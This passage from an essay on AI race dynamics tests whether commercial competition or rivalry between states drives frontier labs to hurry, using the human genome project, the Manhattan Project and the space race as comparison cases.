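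A lab that sells nothing faces the same pressure as its commercial rivals. Those rivals bid up the price of chips and researchers, and they determine how large a frontier model has to be and when a new ability becomes public. Even if nobody in the lab wants money, its founders still have to choose between matching the market's pace and becoming irrelevant.

Defenders of the structural version can also argue that these labs were never free of profit. High-Flyer made its money by trading shares, Google from advertising, and OpenAI's donors mostly from technology companies. I find this less persuasive. Taxes on company profits also pay for universities, and funders put people under pressure to hurry when they want something back, wherever their money came from.

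This argument is stronger when it is based on the results of the spending. High-Flyer bought its 10,000 chips in 2021 without a plan to sell anything, and five years later investors valued DeepSeek at more than $50 billion. Whatever Liang intended, his spending had worked like an investment, and its success attracted people who certainly wanted a return. A hedge fund that finances a frontier lab may be making an ordinary investment, only with a longer wait for returns.

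The main weakness of the structural argument is that rivals can force each other to hurry without a market. Marx's mechanism needs competitors and a penalty for falling behind, and scientists and armies have both. But a company that falls behind can go bankrupt, whereas a scientist who comes second usually keeps her job. A market also supplies far more money than prestige could raise, and lets everyone see each month who is winning. The market therefore probably makes the race faster and harder to leave, but that doesn't show there would be no race without it.

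### Can the structural version be wrong?

A sceptic will object that the structural version can explain any lab. DeepMind counts as commercial because Google owned it, DeepSeek because a hedge fund paid for it, and SSI because it has investors. OpenAI was a nonprofit, but it was competing with Google, so its haste counts as commercial too. If every lab that races is commercial in some sense, no lab could be evidence against the theory, and we can't use it to predict what the next lab will do.

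The structural version does rule out a race in a field with no commercial labs. If it is right, the remaining labs should slow down when all the companies leave, and every lab should speed up when a company enters. For this to be a fair test, defenders have to decide beforehand what makes a lab commercial. Planning to sell the technology is a reasonable standard, but having once received money from a rich person is too broad, because it would cover almost every lab.

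AI can't provide the test, because the frontier has had at least one lab with a commercial owner since Google bought DeepMind in 2014. The sequencing of the human genome comes closer. Governments and charities began that work in 1990 and planned to finish in 2005. In May 1998 a new company, Celera, said it would do the job in three years. Within months the public project had moved its deadline forward to 2003 and added an earlier target for a rough draft, as the structural version predicts. But many of the public scientists also feared that Celera would patent human genes, so they may have hurried because they thought it would be worse if Celera finished first.

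In the study of protein structures mentioned earlier, by contrast, academics rushed their work even though they had nothing to sell. The field had some connection to business, since drug companies use such structures, but the scientists competed mainly with each other. The structural version is wrong if it predicts that academics won't rush at all, but it could still be right that they would rush less than companies.

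Races between states are a more serious problem for the profit explanation. The Manhattan Project had no commercial competitor, and neither did the Soviet Union when it hurried to build its own bomb by 1949. The two countries later raced to the moon with little prospect of selling anything there. Rendall and colleagues mention that writers since Thucydides, the historian of the war between Athens and Sparta, have seen shifts in power between states as a cause of war. Fear of a rival's growth is therefore much older than capitalism. If the profit explanation predicts that rivals won't race when there is no market, these cases refute it.

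One way to defend the profit explanation is to say that states compete on behalf of their businesses. Marx wrote of the recklessness of "every capitalist nation" as well as every capitalist, and Lenin later explained the First World War by the competition for markets and colonies. On this reading, the Soviet Union raced to keep up with a capitalist rival. That may be partly right, but it strengthens the sceptic's objection, because any race can then count as commercial. It also doesn't explain the rivalry between Athens and Sparta, which predated capitalism.

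A narrower prediction survives, which is that labs should be fairly calm if neither a market nor a hostile state is pushing them. The history of the atomic bomb doesn't contradict this, because it shows that enmity between states is enough to cause a race, not that it causes the present one. Rendall and his co-authors don't think China is yet bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, American labs today compete mostly with other companies, which agrees with the structural version.

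The congressional commission's proposed programme would test this. If the United States merged its leading labs into one public project, American companies would no longer compete at the frontier. The project should then slow down if commercial competition had been setting the pace, and keep going just as fast if national rivalry had. Chinese companies would still be selling models, so the test wouldn't remove commercial competition entirely. The Manhattan Project also suggests that a government programme might not slow down even after its rival had stopped.
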